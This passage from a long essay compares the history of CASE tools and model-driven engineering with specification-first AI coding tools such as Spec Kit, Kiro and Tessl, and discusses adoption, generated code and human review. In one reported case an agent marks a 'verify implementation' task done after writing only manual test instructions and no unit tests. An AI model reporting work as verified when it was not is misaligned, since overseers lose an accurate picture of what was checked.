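"The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation" argues that a large gap between buying a technology and using it is more likely when the technology becomes more valuable as more organizations adopt it and is also hard to learn. The first condition gives companies a reason to buy early, and the second leaves many of them stuck after buying. The gap was "very pronounced" for CASE, and smaller but still significant for relational databases and fourth-generation languages. Relational databases became standard anyway, so a gap doesn't prove that a technology will fail. But it does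 make sales a poor guide to the technology's future, and Spec Kit's GitHub stars should be read with the same caution.

### Why teams stopped using the tools

CASE took a long time to learn, and most of the lost productivity fell on early projects. Kemerer quotes a trade publication's advice that buyers should expect half their normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and a gain of 30% to 50% after that. On those figures, a team loses three months' worth of work in the first six months and needs six to ten months of improved productivity to make it up. It therefore breaks even between months 18 and 22, before counting the price of the tools. The projects that Guinan and colleagues studied were planned to last 12 to 18 months, so a company that judged CASE by one such project could have abandoned it before seeing a net benefit.

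Kemerer acknowledged that these forecasts were guesses, because nobody had published data on how long CASE took to learn. Other estimates of the time needed to regain normal productivity ranged from about six months to more than two years. Guinan and colleagues found that teams with more training in operating their tools had more satisfied users but were also more likely to miss their deadlines. Teams that also had general training in software development fell behind schedule less.

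Even trained teams had trouble moving a design from one tool to another. At the insurer Prudential, staff passed information between tools by hand. CCHA Housing, a British housing association, let each analyst build a separate model, then had to combine the models and remove duplicates. The Defense Department tried to solve the problem by making every product work with Logicon's central repository, but as a result Logicon spent nearly a year trying to add a popular Texas Instruments product to the catalogue.

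Lack of integration may also help explain why teams didn't carry their designs through to code. Guinan and colleagues expected teams to use coding tools more once design was finished. Instead, teams' use of design tools fell sharply, and their use of CASE as a whole fell with it.

*The tools also came with a method of working*, and companies differed in how much they had to change to follow it. SoftCo built its tools around a method it had taught every employee for more than a decade, so its projects adopted them without much disruption. ChemCo had no standard method, so its developers had to learn one along with the tools, which they did with extensive training and expensive consultants. The business units were less willing to change, for reasons that better software wouldn't have removed. The new method required them to share data they had always controlled and to pay for databases that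 would mostly benefit others. One manager told Orlikowski that "people don't want to share data".

Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute warned in *CASE Planning and the Software Process* (1989) that automation makes an effective process more effective and a chaotic one even worse. Guinan and colleagues reported results that fit this warning, but they also found that some teams with high-quality design documents used the tools less. In interviews, developers said the excitement around CASE had put them off, even when they expected the tools to improve their work.

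CASE was poorly suited to maintenance, the work of correcting and changing software already in use. A company's existing programs had no models in the repository, and Jones found that the tools for recovering a design from old code still needed a lot of human help. Many companies could therefore use CASE only for new systems, and they had to keep the repository going for as long as they maintained those systems. Eastern Electricity, a British power distributor, found that developers were tempted to go back to their old tools, usually the programming language Cobol, whenever a problem came up. A developer who fixes a generated program directly in Cobol leaves the model out of date, an earlier form of specification decay. Jones doesn't report how often this happened, and the study by Guinan and colleagues covered only new development.

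### Who reviewed the models

CASE diagrams gave the future users of a system a chance to correct it before anyone wrote the code. Yorkshire Water projected the tool's screen onto a wall so that users and developers could discuss a design. The Yorkshire police included users in the development team because they expected users to be wary of an approach they didn't understand. Both organizations told Jones that involving users helped, but Jones doesn't record what mistakes the users found or whether they would have found them without the diagrams.

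Jones expected user participation to produce systems closer to what people needed, but had no data to confirm it. The Butler Cox records covered size, effort and errors, so a system that ran without errors but didn't do what users needed would have counted as a success. Guinan and colleagues asked users whether they were satisfied with the finished systems, but a satisfied user may never have looked at a model. The record of CASE is therefore much better evidence about whether companies used the tools than about whether people could find errors by reading what the tools produced.

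Easier editing also made it harder to finish a design. At Norwich Union and Volkswagen Audi's British business, developers and users kept adding features that the applications didn't need. Extel Finance, a financial information service, found that its tool encouraged endless revisions. Its developers began working out their data models on a whiteboard and opened the CASE tool only when they were close to what they wanted.

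## What happened to model-driven engineering

Code generators had done better than any other kind of CASE tool in Jones's records. MDE put them at the centre of development, using them to produce code from precise models. In 2001 the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium that sets software standards, published the best-known version of the idea, Model Driven Architecture (MDA).

Many developers drew their models in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), OMG's standard family of software diagrams. Some designed a domain-specific language (DSL), a small notation for one kind of system, such as printers or pension rules. LieberLieber's *Modeling languages in industry* (2012) summarizes a survey of 250 practitioners in which 85% used UML and 40% designed their own DSLs.

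### From a model to code that nobody edits

Suppose the clinic's developers have a DSL for describing the records their website keeps. They could write the session rule like this:

```
entity Session {
    nurse: Nurse
    lastActivity: Time
    timeout: 30 minutes
}
```

A generator reads the model and writes code by fixed rules. One rule might turn every entity into a Java class, and another might give any entity with a timeout a method for checking whether the time has run out. The output would look roughly like this:

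```
// Generated from the clinic model. Do not edit.
public class Session {
    private Nurse nurse;
    private Instant lastActivity;

    public boolean isExpired(Instant now) {
        return lastActivity.plus(Duration.ofMinutes(30)).isBefore(now);
    }
}
```

The same version of the generator always produces the same code from the same model. It can also write the other files that depend on the model. *MDD Adoption in a Small Company* (Tomassetti, Torchiano and Bazzani, 2013) describes a DSL built for Trim, a small Italian software firm. From a few lines defining a component, the generator wrote a Java class, a second class that converted data to and from the database format, and part of a configuration file. The whole project needed only about 1,000 lines of the DSL.

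The journal editorial *Why it is so hard to use Models in Software Development* explains that developers leave the generated Java alone because, if the code stays hidden, nobody using it has to inspect it and the team can regenerate it whenever the model changes. Keeping the code hidden is harder when it turns out to be wrong, a problem the editorial also raises.

### What happens to a hand edit

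After a complaint about security, a developer opens the generated Java file and changes the website's automatic logout from 30 minutes to 15. A month later a colleague adds a line to the model, `ward: Ward`, and runs the generator, which rewrites the whole file. The new field appears, and the limit goes back to 30 minutes. The generator gives no warning because it reads only the model. Unless someone wrote a separate test for the 15-minute limit, the clinic may not find out until a nurse notices that an unattended computer is still logged in.

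Regenerating the code from the model overwrites the edit, so the clinic loses the correction. With a prose specification, the same edit would have left the document out of date instead.

Some teams ban hand edits to generated code. This works as long as developers can get what they need by changing the model or the generator. Whittle, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013), in *Industrial Adoption of Model-Driven Engineering*, describe a company that had no control over its generator's rules. Its developers edited the generated code directly, so the company needed another process to manage their edits.

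Trim used "protected regions", marked parts of a generated file that the generator does not overwrite. If the 15-minute limit were in a protected region, it would survive regeneration, but the model would still contain 30, so anyone reviewing it would see the wrong number. Tomassetti and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users consider protected regions bad practice. Trim's managers wanted them because the files then looked much like hand-written code, which would make it cheaper to abandon MDE if it failed. Trim's developers also wrote their business logic in these regions. The model therefore described how the components fitted together, but much of what they did with the data was only in the code.

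Teams that draw models without generating code don't lose edits this way, but their models go out of date. Forward and Lethbridge (2008) found that developers used modelling tools mainly for documentation and early design, and generated little code with them. Of the 113 people they surveyed, 68% agreed that keeping the model up to date with the code was a problem.

### How much companies gained

The broadest evidence comes from *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield, 2014), which is based on a survey of 450 practitioners and interviews with 22 more from 17 companies. Most companies seemed to gain 20% to 30% in productivity, but reports ranged from a 27% loss to an 800% gain.

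Those extremes come from an earlier review, Mohagheghi and Dehlen's *Where is the Proof?*, and neither is good evidence of what a typical company could expect. The 27% loss comes from two developers who built one module twice, and it shrinks to 10% when problems with immature tools are excluded. The 800% gain appears to be Motorola's estimate that MDE had made it two to eight times as productive. Motorola had no common baseline for that estimate, and eight times the output would be a gain of 700%.

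Mohagheghi and Dehlen also found several small comparisons:

| Organization | Comparison | Result with MDE |
|---|---|---|
| Middleware Company, for the tool vendor Compuware | Two teams built the same application | 35% less time (330 hours against 507.5) |
| WM-Data | Two developers rebuilt part of a business application | 24% higher productivity than the baseline |
| WesternGeco | 24 developers received four tasks, but only eight people finished | No difference |
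| Enabler | Two developers built a module twice | 27% lower productivity |
| France Telecom | Developers built and changed five units of software | 20% higher productivity in design and 69% in coding, before the cost of tools |

France Telecom spent about one person-year building its tools. Only seven of the 25 papers in the review covered completed projects, and Mohagheghi and Dehlen warn that companies are more likely to publish successes than failures.

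Whittle and colleagues concluded that a gain of 20% to 30% wasn't enough to justify adopting MDE, because training and reorganization could easily use it up. Companies that adopted MDE usually wanted to do something they couldn't do before. A large printer manufacturer, for example, turned to MDE because software was delaying its new printers, and reported ten years later that software was no longer the problem.

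*The main benefit was a clearer architecture*, meaning the way a program is divided into parts and how those parts fit together. All the interviewees said model-driven engineering made it easier to define an architecture explicitly. When developers noticed that they kept writing similar code, they would create a domain-specific language and a generator for the pattern, and so write down a design rule they had previously followed without stating it. At one company, developers came to understand a system much better by separating the simple parts, which a generator could write, from the complex parts that needed experienced programmers. These benefits came from building the models and generators, so a manager who only approved a finished model wouldn't necessarily share them.

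Success was more common in narrow domains, where developers could sometimes build a DSL and its generator in two weeks. Companies rarely generated whole systems. Successful efforts usually began with small teams trying MDE for themselves, while programmes imposed by senior management tended to struggle. One company made a commercial tool compulsory, but it didn't fit the way its developers worked, so they modified it, altered the generated code and bypassed the tool when they had to. Successful local efforts often ran into trouble when a company tried to extend them to everyone.

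The survey can't show how common MDE was, because Whittle and colleagues sought people with experience of it, partly through OMG's own website. Most of their interviewees were also positive about it. The survey is more useful for learning what experienced users thought had worked.

*Empirical assessment of MDE in industry* (Hutchinson, Whittle and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper from the same project, reports answers to paired questions, one favourable to MDE and one unfavourable. One question asked whether code generation was an important part of the respondent's productivity gains, and its pair asked whether integrating generated code into existing projects was a significant problem (wording reproduced in Atlee's 2012 university lecture slides, *CS 846*). According to the summary in *UML in Practice* (Petre, 2013), the gains from generation tended to outweigh the losses from integration.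 The answers are users' opinions of their own projects, so they don't measure the size of either effect.

### The cost of certifying generated code

The example in Whittle and colleagues' 2014 article that matters most for human oversight is about government information systems, whose code had to be certified before a government could use them. Commercial generators had produced inefficient, hard-to-read code, and the cost of certification rose eightfold.

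An increase that large can easily outweigh the savings in programming. If a generator makes programmers 25% more productive, they need 20% less time. If certification becomes eight times as expensive, it adds seven times the original certification cost. The programming savings cover that only if certification originally cost less than 0.20 ÷ 7, or about 3%, of what the programming cost.

This is a single case, described in one sentence that doesn't show how much of the increase came from unreadable code and how much from inefficiency. Other companies had different experiences. One interviewee in Whittle and colleagues' 2013 paper, which reuses 19 of the project's interviews and adds 20 new ones, says that certifiers looked at the modelling method and accepted it as clear and comprehensive. Others found certification harder because government procedures didn't cover generated code.

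Motorola, which built its own generators, reported that it needed fewer inspections and that their pace rose from 100 lines of code an hour to between 300 and 1,000. It also found that simulating its models caught about 30% more defects than its most rigorous inspections. Mohagheghi and Dehlen don't say whether the inspectors were reading models or generated code, so the change in speed is hard to interpret. But Motorola's experience suggests that generated code doesn't have to make checking more work, at least when a company controls its own generator and can test its models by running them.

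In safety-critical work, regulators still expect evidence about the code itself. According to AdaCore's *Code Generation Whitepaper*, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires the same level of verification for generated code as for hand-written code. LDRA's *Testing auto generated code for safety critical systems* quotes ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, which requires evidence that source code complies with its design even when a team works from models. Both companies sell tools for this market and benefit from strict requirements, but a success story from another vendor, MathWorks, is consistent with their account. *BAE Systems Delivers DO-178B Level A Flight Software on Schedule* describes how engineers used models to generate flight-critical software for a business jet. The code went through a review and formal verification, a mathematical check, before regulators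 approved it.

In Piskala's example of car software, nobody edits the generated C code. But manufacturers can forbid people to edit generated code and still have to check it, so the example is only a partial precedent for reviewing specifications instead of code.

### Whether people could read the models

Petre interviewed 50 professional software engineers, each from a different company, whether or not they used UML. Thirty-five didn't use it. Eleven used parts of it informally, three generated code from it, and one, to satisfy managers or clients, produced UML diagrams after the design was finished. None described their own current use as wholehearted. Two came from companies that had once committed to UML from the top down, and some groups in both companies still used it wholeheartedly. Petre doesn't claim that these proportions hold for the whole profession.

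Clients had particular trouble with UML. Two engineers had used it on earlier projects because clients asked for it, with results they called "disastrous". The clients refused to approve the models, which they found too detailed and impossible to understand. A third engineer objected to asking a customer to sign off "something that he isn't able to comprehend". Another had spent several days presenting a diagram of a client's entire software structure. The diagram covered many pages and came with thousands of words of explanation.

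Software developers had difficulties too. Petre cites a survey by Nugroho and Chaudron of 80 professional developers who used UML. Of these, 29% said that hard-to-understand models "often" or "very often" led to implementation problems, and another 64% said they sometimes did.

The engineers in Petre's study who liked UML kept their diagrams small. They used them to think through a design, discuss it with colleagues or draw out requirements from technically minded clients, and often threw them away afterwards. Such diagrams are easy to read partly because they leave out most of the system, which also means a code generator couldn't build the system from them.

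Volvo Cars found a similar conflict when it began generating code from Simulink, a tool it had previously used for specifications and prototypes. One Volvo interviewee praised Simulink because architects, engineers and testers could all understand the models. But the design rules that made a model readable differed from those that suited the code generator, and the change took substantial effort. A model that people find easy to review may need reworking before a generator can use it, and may then be harder to review.

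Software architects told Whittle and colleagues that they sometimes made their models more complicated on purpose, because managers took a simple model as a sign that nobody had thought it through. One manager saw a good abstract model of a system's architecture and concluded that the architects weren't working hard enough.

### One generator over most of a decade

Craveiro's *Experience Report of Industrial Adoption of Model Driven Development* describes a system that a large financial company began building around 2010. A single document in XML, a text format, defined the system's types of data and how they related. A generator turned it into matching code in C#, C++ and Java. Developers reviewed changes to the document as they would review code, and the company allowed no hand edits to the generated code. Because the document covered only the structure of the data, developers wrote nearly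 all of the system's behaviour by hand.

The generator helped a lot at first. A developer could produce 30 data types in half an hour instead of days, and could be confident that they would work with programs in all three languages. The team released a new version every two weeks, and the business considered the system very successful.

Problems appeared as the system grew. The generator's designers had insisted that the code be almost identical in every language, so it didn't follow the normal style of any of them. It also supported only simple lists, so a program might have to search a whole list to find one value, where an ordinary C# program would have used a faster lookup structure. In parts of the system, developers wrote what they called a "shadow model" by hand, which consisted of their own versions of the data types and code to translate between those and the generated ones.

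By then the company had little reason to pay for a better generator, since its customers would see no new features. So much hand-written code depended on the generated code that large changes to either had become difficult. One engineer thought the generator had sped up the early work and "probably slowed things down thereafter".

Craveiro worked on the system for its first three years and interviewed only three people, who talked mostly about the drawbacks. But the account shows that developers moved some of the system's design into code that the official model didn't describe, which a ban on hand edits can't prevent. Although regeneration kept the model and its generated code in agreement, a reviewer could have found the model correct and still missed how those parts of the system worked.

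### Where model-driven engineering survived

The ambition to model whole systems in a standard notation and generate the code from those models largely failed. Only two of the 22 people Whittle and colleagues interviewed said they used Model Driven Architecture. But companies kept using model-driven engineering if they built many similar products or had engineers who already thought in models.

Tolvanen and Kelly, in *Model-Driven Development Challenges and Solutions*, report that model-driven engineering was common in product development, particularly in the car, telecommunications and banking industries, but less common in consulting, outsourced projects and internal IT departments. They suggest this explains why Petre found so little modelling while Whittle and colleagues found it in many industries. Tolvanen and Kelly sell a tool for building domain-specific languages, and they report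 that its users became five to ten times as productive on the tasks they moved to it. Those tasks were narrow and chosen as suitable, so the figures don't contradict the much smaller gains elsewhere.

Volvo's work on electric propulsion shows why cars suited model-driven engineering (MDE). An industry standard had already determined which tool to use, and one engineer described the software as taking in a few signals, making a few decisions and producing some output. Ericsson's radio base station unit had used MDE since the late 1980s. One of its engineers later moved to a project written directly in C++ and spent a lot of time on message-handling problems that the modelling tool had taken care of. But a system architect at Ericsson said the tools had been easier to use five years earlier, when the company still had in-house experts to help.

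Smaller generators became an ordinary part of programming, often without the name MDE. With Protocol Buffers, for example, a developer lists the fields in a message and a generator writes the code that stores and reads it. *Survey of Special Purpose Code Generators* notes that developers aren't meant to modify the output of such tools or, in some cases, even inspect it. The generator has a limited job, and developers write the program's more complicated behaviour elsewhere. Low-code tools apply a similar idea to business software. People assemble an application from forms, data tables and workflow diagrams, and the tool generates the program or runs the model directly.

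## The case that the same failures will return, and where the comparison breaks

Böckeler began her career on projects that relied heavily on MDE. Her teams described an application's screens in their own notation and built generators that turned the descriptions into code. In September 2025 she tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl, and Tessl kept reminding her of that work.

### Three tools and three tasks

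Böckeler tried Kiro on a small bug and Spec Kit on a medium-sized feature, a pop-up window summarizing data from an existing dashboard. With Tessl, she generated a specification from a JavaScript file in an existing program, then regenerated the code from that specification.

In one of Kiro's user stories for the bug, a developer wants a function to "handle edge cases gracefully", which gives a reviewer nothing definite to check. Some of Spec Kit's repetitive files already contained code. Böckeler never finished the feature. She thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reviewing its files, and would have felt more in control.

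The agent didn't reliably follow the documents either. It duplicated existing classes and applied one article of the project's constitution far beyond what the task needed. Böckeler also struggled to tell which decisions belonged in the description of behaviour and which in the technical plan, and the tutorials were inconsistent about this.

In her view, MDE was never widely adopted for business applications because it sat at an awkward level of abstraction and brought too much overhead. Language models remove some of that overhead, since nobody has to build a generator or learn a fixed notation. But she worries that teams might end up with the drawbacks of both approaches: "Inflexibility and non-determinism."

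MDE developers who accepted a ban on editing generated code could at least count on getting the same program each time. A spec-as-source team accepts the ban without that guarantee. Suppose the clinic wants to reword the message its website shows nurses when a session ends. A developer changes one sentence in the specification and the agent regenerates the code. The code may now count an automatic page refresh as activity, although nobody touched that rule, so somebody has to recheck the timeout after a change to the message.

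Böckeler wrote that a fair evaluation would need problems of several sizes in both new and existing codebases. She directed her warning about combined drawbacks mainly at spec-as-source, and she often writes some form of specification herself before giving an agent a task.

### The waterfall argument

A month later, Zaninotto (2025) made a broader criticism in *Spec-Driven Development: The Waterfall Strikes Back*, arguing that specification-first tools revive waterfall development. In waterfall, a team completes its documentation before it starts coding, so that programmers only have to translate the documents into code. A plan made before any code exists accumulates assumptions. Each document also depends on the one before it, so a wrong assumption can spread through all of them before anyone tries the software.

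Zaninotto, who founded the software company Marmelab, gives the example of a developer who wanted to display the current date in a time-tracking app. Spec Kit produced eight files and 1,300 lines of text. Such technical documents already contain code, so developers review code there and again in the finished program. Zaninotto says this doubles review time and that developers spend 80% of their time reading, though neither figure comes from a measurement. The agent also marked a task called "verify implementation" as done after writing instructions for testing by hand but no unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code).

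Zaninotto also doubts that many people could review these documents properly, because it takes someone who knows the business to catch a wrong requirement and a programmer to catch a wrong design. The clinic would need a nurse to check the requirements and a developer to check the design.

Zaninotto prefers to build in small steps and correct the running software. A 3D sculpting program took about ten hours to build this way, with short, often vague instructions and no specification. But Zaninotto describes working without looking at the code, so this approach gives up human review of both documents and code and relies on people noticing faults as they use the product. That suits a sculpting tool, because the user sees at once when something goes wrong. A clinic, though, might not discover that its unattended computers stay logged in until someone has used one to read a patient's record.

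Kent Beck, who codified test-driven development, objects that the descriptions he has seen have teams write the whole specification first, as if "you aren't going to learn anything during implementation" that would change it (quoted in *Fragments*, 2026). Even in the sympathetic *the spec driven development triangle* (2026), the main lesson is that implementing the code improves the specification.

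Supporters reply that the critics misunderstand the method. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, agrees that requirements are incomplete and conflicting, and advises against writing the whole specification up front. The team still tries and revises, but it revises the specification instead of the code. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and has written for Kiro's blog. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, describe a similar cycle, in which the agent stops to ask when something is ambiguous. Garner (2026), in *On co-specs and tri-checks*, thinks both camps are right, and that specifications can be agile if they develop alongside the code. Martinelli (2026), in *Good Developers Are Not Wary. They Are Asking the Right Questions*, says that many of the sceptics' questions already have answers,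 although Martinelli sells training in the method.

The replies show that specification-first development doesn't require a complete plan, but not that people will work in small steps. On a 2026 Thoughtworks podcast, Laura Tacho of AWS said developers had asked her how to revise a specification and whether that was allowed. Böckeler, the host, thought someone could easily spend two days perfecting the specification for one feature and then notice something missing within two seconds of seeing the finished page.

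Tacho answers that a team with a backlog of specifications waiting for somebody else to implement isn't doing spec-driven development. Under Díaz and colleagues' definition, a team likewise settles disagreements between specification and code "never by silent edits". Both rules are sensible, but they exclude the failures from the definition without making them less likely. A defender of CASE could similarly have said that the developers at Eastern Electricity who were tempted back to Cobol weren't really doing CASE.

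### What has become easier

Several causes of the earlier trouble have changed, though not all in the same direction.

| Cause of trouble | CASE and MDE | Specification-first AI coding |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | Diagrams or special languages that took training | Ordinary prose, sometimes in fixed sentence patterns |
| Writing the description | People did it by hand | An agent can draft it in minutes |
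| Checking its form | An editor could reject an invalid model | An AI system can comment, but prose has no grammar to enforce |
| Getting a generator | Companies bought one or built their own | A general-purpose agent does the job |
| Existing programs | They had no models, and recovering a design took much human work | The agent can read the code, but may miss parts of it |
| Producing the code | Fixed rules gave the same result each time | Results vary |

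Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026), in *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, blame MDE's decline mainly on the difficulty of turning a client's requirements into a good model, which they say fewer and fewer professionals can do. Writing the specification in prose removes the notation from that task, so a nurse who couldn't read a UML diagram can read "30 minutes of inactivity". But somebody still has to work out what the clinic needs, which is difficult with or without diagrams.

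Prose also leaves more room for misunderstanding. Brooker gives an example in an earlier essay, *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* (2025). Paxos is a method for keeping several computers in agreement, and programmers who implement it commonly introduce the same bug because of an ambiguity in the paper that explains it. The paper's author, Leslie Lamport, has said that prose isn't the way to describe algorithms precisely.

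Brooker answers that people have always specified almost all programs in ordinary language and dealt with the ambiguity by talking. If a customer asks for a daily average, the developer asks whether that means the mean or the median. An agent can now take part in the same conversation. This works when one side notices an ambiguity, but the clinic's "inactivity" could easily go unquestioned because everyone thinks they know what it means. Brooker concedes that a wrong answer may not look wrong, and expects people to go back to code or formal notation where precision matters.

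The reduction in tool-building work is a clearer break with the past. In *From Code Generation to Application Generation, Part 5*, Ferosh Jacob (2026) recalls that new requirements usually meant changing the model-driven engineering (MDE) framework, and that many teams spent more effort on models and generators than on software. *From Sketches to Specs* (Seyff and Glinz, 2026) asks whether specification-first development is just MDE under a new name. One reason it gives for thinking otherwise is that a general-purpose agent can use a project's own vocabulary without tools built for it. If so, a project like France Telecom's would not need a person-year of tool building.

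According to Kemerer's figures, a CASE team could need 18 months or more to break even. A team that can try Spec Kit in an afternoon has less reason to abandon it during a long productivity slump, but it has also invested so little that it can drop the tool after one annoying week.

The newer tools have had mixed results with existing code. Böckeler said on the podcast that one of the newer workflow tools had read a codebase and pointed out gaps in her rough description of a feature, which no CASE tool could have done. But Zaninotto reports that agents navigate code by searching text and often miss existing functions that need changing. In Zaninotto's experience, the specifications become less accurate as an application grows, and the method is "mostly unusable" on large existing codebases.

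### A generator that doesn't follow fixed rules

Supporters have a precedent for leaving generated code unread. GeneXus is a commercial platform for building business applications. Di Santi describes how developers using it maintained a data dictionary, business rules and report definitions, and didn't read the Cobol, Java or C# that the platform generated from them.

In model-driven engineering, developers could leave generated code unread because the generator applied fixed rules to a formal model. Cabot (2026) explains in *Vibe-driven model-based engineering* that every project for the same kind of platform uses the same code templates, so the templates are worth testing exhaustively or even certifying. If the templates work and the model is right, the code will be right. An AI agent interprets each specification afresh, so its success on one project is weaker evidence that it will succeed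 on the next.

In a variant of the compiler comparison, Brooker describes specifications as the next step after switches, gates, instructions and lines of code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) points out that programming languages preserved the meaning of what programmers wrote, which that history leaves out. Programmers gave up control over details as they moved from assembly language to C and Python, but `x + y` still adds in Python.

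*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) presents the method as a way to join "LLM fluency" to the rigour of specifications. In this account, formal techniques could guarantee that a program was correct but were hard to scale, while language models scale easily. That guarantee, however, depended on a formal specification and a strict procedure for deriving the program from it. A team that replaces the specification with prose and the procedure with a language model can scale more easily but no longer has the guarantee.

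Brooker's 2026 essay calls non-determinism no big deal and leaves the argument for a later post. Wayne's point about sets of acceptable programs partly supports this, because variation is harmless in details the clinic doesn't care about. Variation does harm where the specification omits something that matters or describes it vaguely, and those are also the places a reviewer is most likely to overlook.

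### Specifications that nobody had to write

CASE and MDE had an unintended safeguard in that at least one person had usually thought about each part of a model, even if the model was wrong or clients couldn't read it. An analyst who drew the clinic's data model, for example, had to decide what a session was and could explain the decision afterwards.

An agent can now draft the specification as well as the code. On the podcast, Tacho said neither developers nor business staff typically write these documents by hand. If an agent fills in the 30-minute limit and then writes the plan, the tests and the program, they will all use the same limit, but that consistency will be no evidence that 30 minutes suits a clinic.

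Gonzalez thinks OpenAI's Symphony specification already shows the problem. She considers one section, on how the program queries a project-tracking service, a collection of "specification-shaped" sentences without a view of the larger purpose. She infers from the style that an AI system wrote it.

There is some evidence that agents are weak at drafting specifications. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the best model solved only 20.2% of tasks that required executable specifications for whole repositories. Newer models may do much better, and executable specifications are harder to write than prose. Zaninotto also grants that agents occasionally spot cases a developer would have missed.

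A better drafter doesn't restore the old protection, though. People used to come to understand a specification by writing it, since writing "30 minutes" meant choosing that number. Now they have to read the specification closely to understand it. A busy team can skip that, and even someone who reads a long, fluent document can pass over the number without considering it.

### Putting a precise model in between

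Some modelling researchers want to combine AI agents with a return to formal models. In Cabot's preferred arrangement, an agent drafts a precise model, a person checks it, and a conventional generator produces the code by fixed rules. Where the generator can't produce the code, as with a page's visual styling, another agent writes it from the model. The clinic would get its draft quickly and the same timeout code each time.

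This fixes the unpredictable step but brings back the notation. Cabot says people need some modelling skill, at least to understand what the agent proposes, and would like everyone to learn it. Some clients of Petre's engineers refused to approve UML models because they couldn't follow them. Cabot's fallback is to have agents explain the model in words or build a prototype for people to try. The reviewer then depends on the explanation being accurate.

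In a research proposal, Seyff and Glinz describe a process that starts with the people who need the software. Nurses, for example, would sketch with developers on a shared surface while an AI system identified the types of things in the sketch and restated them in sentences such as "each order belongs to one customer". Anyone who disagreed could say so and change the drawing. The system would flag vague points without settling them, because a silent guess would commit people to a choice they never saw. After the session, it would produce a small project language and written requirements for the coding agent. Seyff and Glinz leave open whether this would work.

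Calamo and colleagues built ARTHUR, a system that combines a conventional code generator with agents. The generator turns a UML model into an old-fashioned Java program, the agents rewrite that program for modern web frameworks, and tests derived from the model check that its structure has not changed. The generator covers classes, relationships and changes of state, but no business logic. The eight test cases came from university courses, where teachers had refined the descriptions over more than ten years until they were clear and complete. A company's first description of a new system is unlikely to be as clear or complete.

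Not all working developers are persuaded that code should be generated from visual models. In *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development*, Jeremy Miller (2026) rejects talk of a "Waterfall Renaissance" and values specifications that people can read and a computer can run as tests. He finds visual models useful for discovering and reviewing requirements, but is "extremely dubious" about generating application code from them beyond simple scaffolding. Miller develops programming tools and competes with companies that sell visual modelling languages. Still, his preference is close to the practice of the UML users in Petre's study, who sketched diagrams, talked them over and threw them away.

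### Six predictions

If specification-first development repeats the history of CASE and MDE, six things should happen. Each can be checked against what teams do.

1. Adoption will outrun sustained use. The test is how many of the teams that install a tool are still writing or updating specifications six months or a year later. Downloads and GitHub stars can't settle this, and neither can a survey that asks only whether a company has tried the method. The prediction fails if most teams that start are still using specifications for much of their work.

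2. Use will narrow to some kinds of work. MDE lasted longest where companies built many similar products, while Zaninotto expects specification-first tools to do best on new projects. The test is to compare how often teams write specifications for new systems, large features, small changes and bug fixes. Similar rates across all four, after the trial period, would count against the prediction.

3. Specifications and code will diverge. An article in ACM Queue named this tendency as one of the main limits on the value of models. Brooker expects the reverse, because most changes will start in the specification and flow down to the code. The test is to compare a sample of requirements with the program's behaviour at delivery and again some months later. A mismatch at delivery points to implementation drift, and one that appears only later points to specification decay.

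4. Effort saved in writing will return in checking. The test is the total human time for each finished change, including reading specifications, reviewing code, answering the agent's questions and repairing faults after release. A fall in coding time alone proves little. If total time falls and the number of faults doesn't rise, the prediction is wrong.

5. The main gain will be clearer thinking. Brooker believes the largest gain comes from giving agents a clear enough map to work alone for long periods. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare teams that work out the specification themselves with teams that approve an agent's draft of similar length and detail. If the benefit comes from thinking, the first group should build fewer things that nobody wanted. If it comes from better instructions, the groups should do about equally well.

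6. Imposed adoption will meet resistance. Böckeler says some organizations ask Thoughtworks how to get every developer onto a single workflow. The test is whether teams that were told to use one drop it or work around it more often than teams that chose it. Repository histories can expose one kind of workaround, since they record when each file first appeared. A specification that arrives after the code it supposedly guided resembles the after-the-fact UML diagrams in Petre's study.

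## The case that detailed specifications will matter less as models improve

The comparison with CASE and MDE assumes that teams will keep needing detailed descriptions, but some developers expect that need to fade. They think a long specification makes up for a weak agent, and that a better agent will work out most of the detail from a short request and the existing code.

Thoughtworks (2026) described two emerging camps in the April edition of its Technology Radar, a regular review of tools and methods. One relies on steadily improving agents "with minimal structure", while the other prefers defined workflows and detailed specifications. Peter Steinberger, a developer who runs three to eight agents at once, belongs to the first. Willison (2025) recommended his essay *Just Talk To It* and noted that he had given up spec-driven development in favour of plain conversation with the agents.

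At the clinic, a developer who holds this view might type "log nurses out when they walk away from the computer". The agent would find the code that handles sessions, follow the project's existing style, and write and test the change, without needing a plan or a task list.

Detailed guidance also has drawbacks. Some Thoughtworks teams kept adding project context until the agent's instructions grew so long that its work suffered. Others complained that Spec Kit's wordy documents were tiring to read. If each new model needs less guidance, the benefit of providing it will shrink while these problems remain.

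But a specification can help the agent write better code, and it can also help the overseer, the person who decides whether the result is acceptable. Most experiments measure only whether it helps the agent.

### Weak agents gain more from structure

In InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, Nitin Garg tested whether writing a specification first improves a model's code. The task was a banking service that had to obey 20 rules, such as never creating or destroying money in a transfer. A weak model had a pass rate of 23.8% when asked simply for code, and did no better when one prompt asked for a specification followed by the code. When it wrote a specification and then implemented it in a fresh step, the rate rose about 21 points, to 45%. A strong model gained only about two points because it already did the task well.

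The sample size was four, so the weak model's gain could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18). The two-step method also ran the model twice, and any second pass might have helped.

Garg then gave two strong assistants ten families of easy, single-function tasks. They scored 59% when they wrote the code straight away, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about edge cases first but wrote no specification. The difference between 92% and 95% wasn't statistically significant. So on easy tasks, most of the benefit came from thinking before coding, which an agent can do without producing a document.

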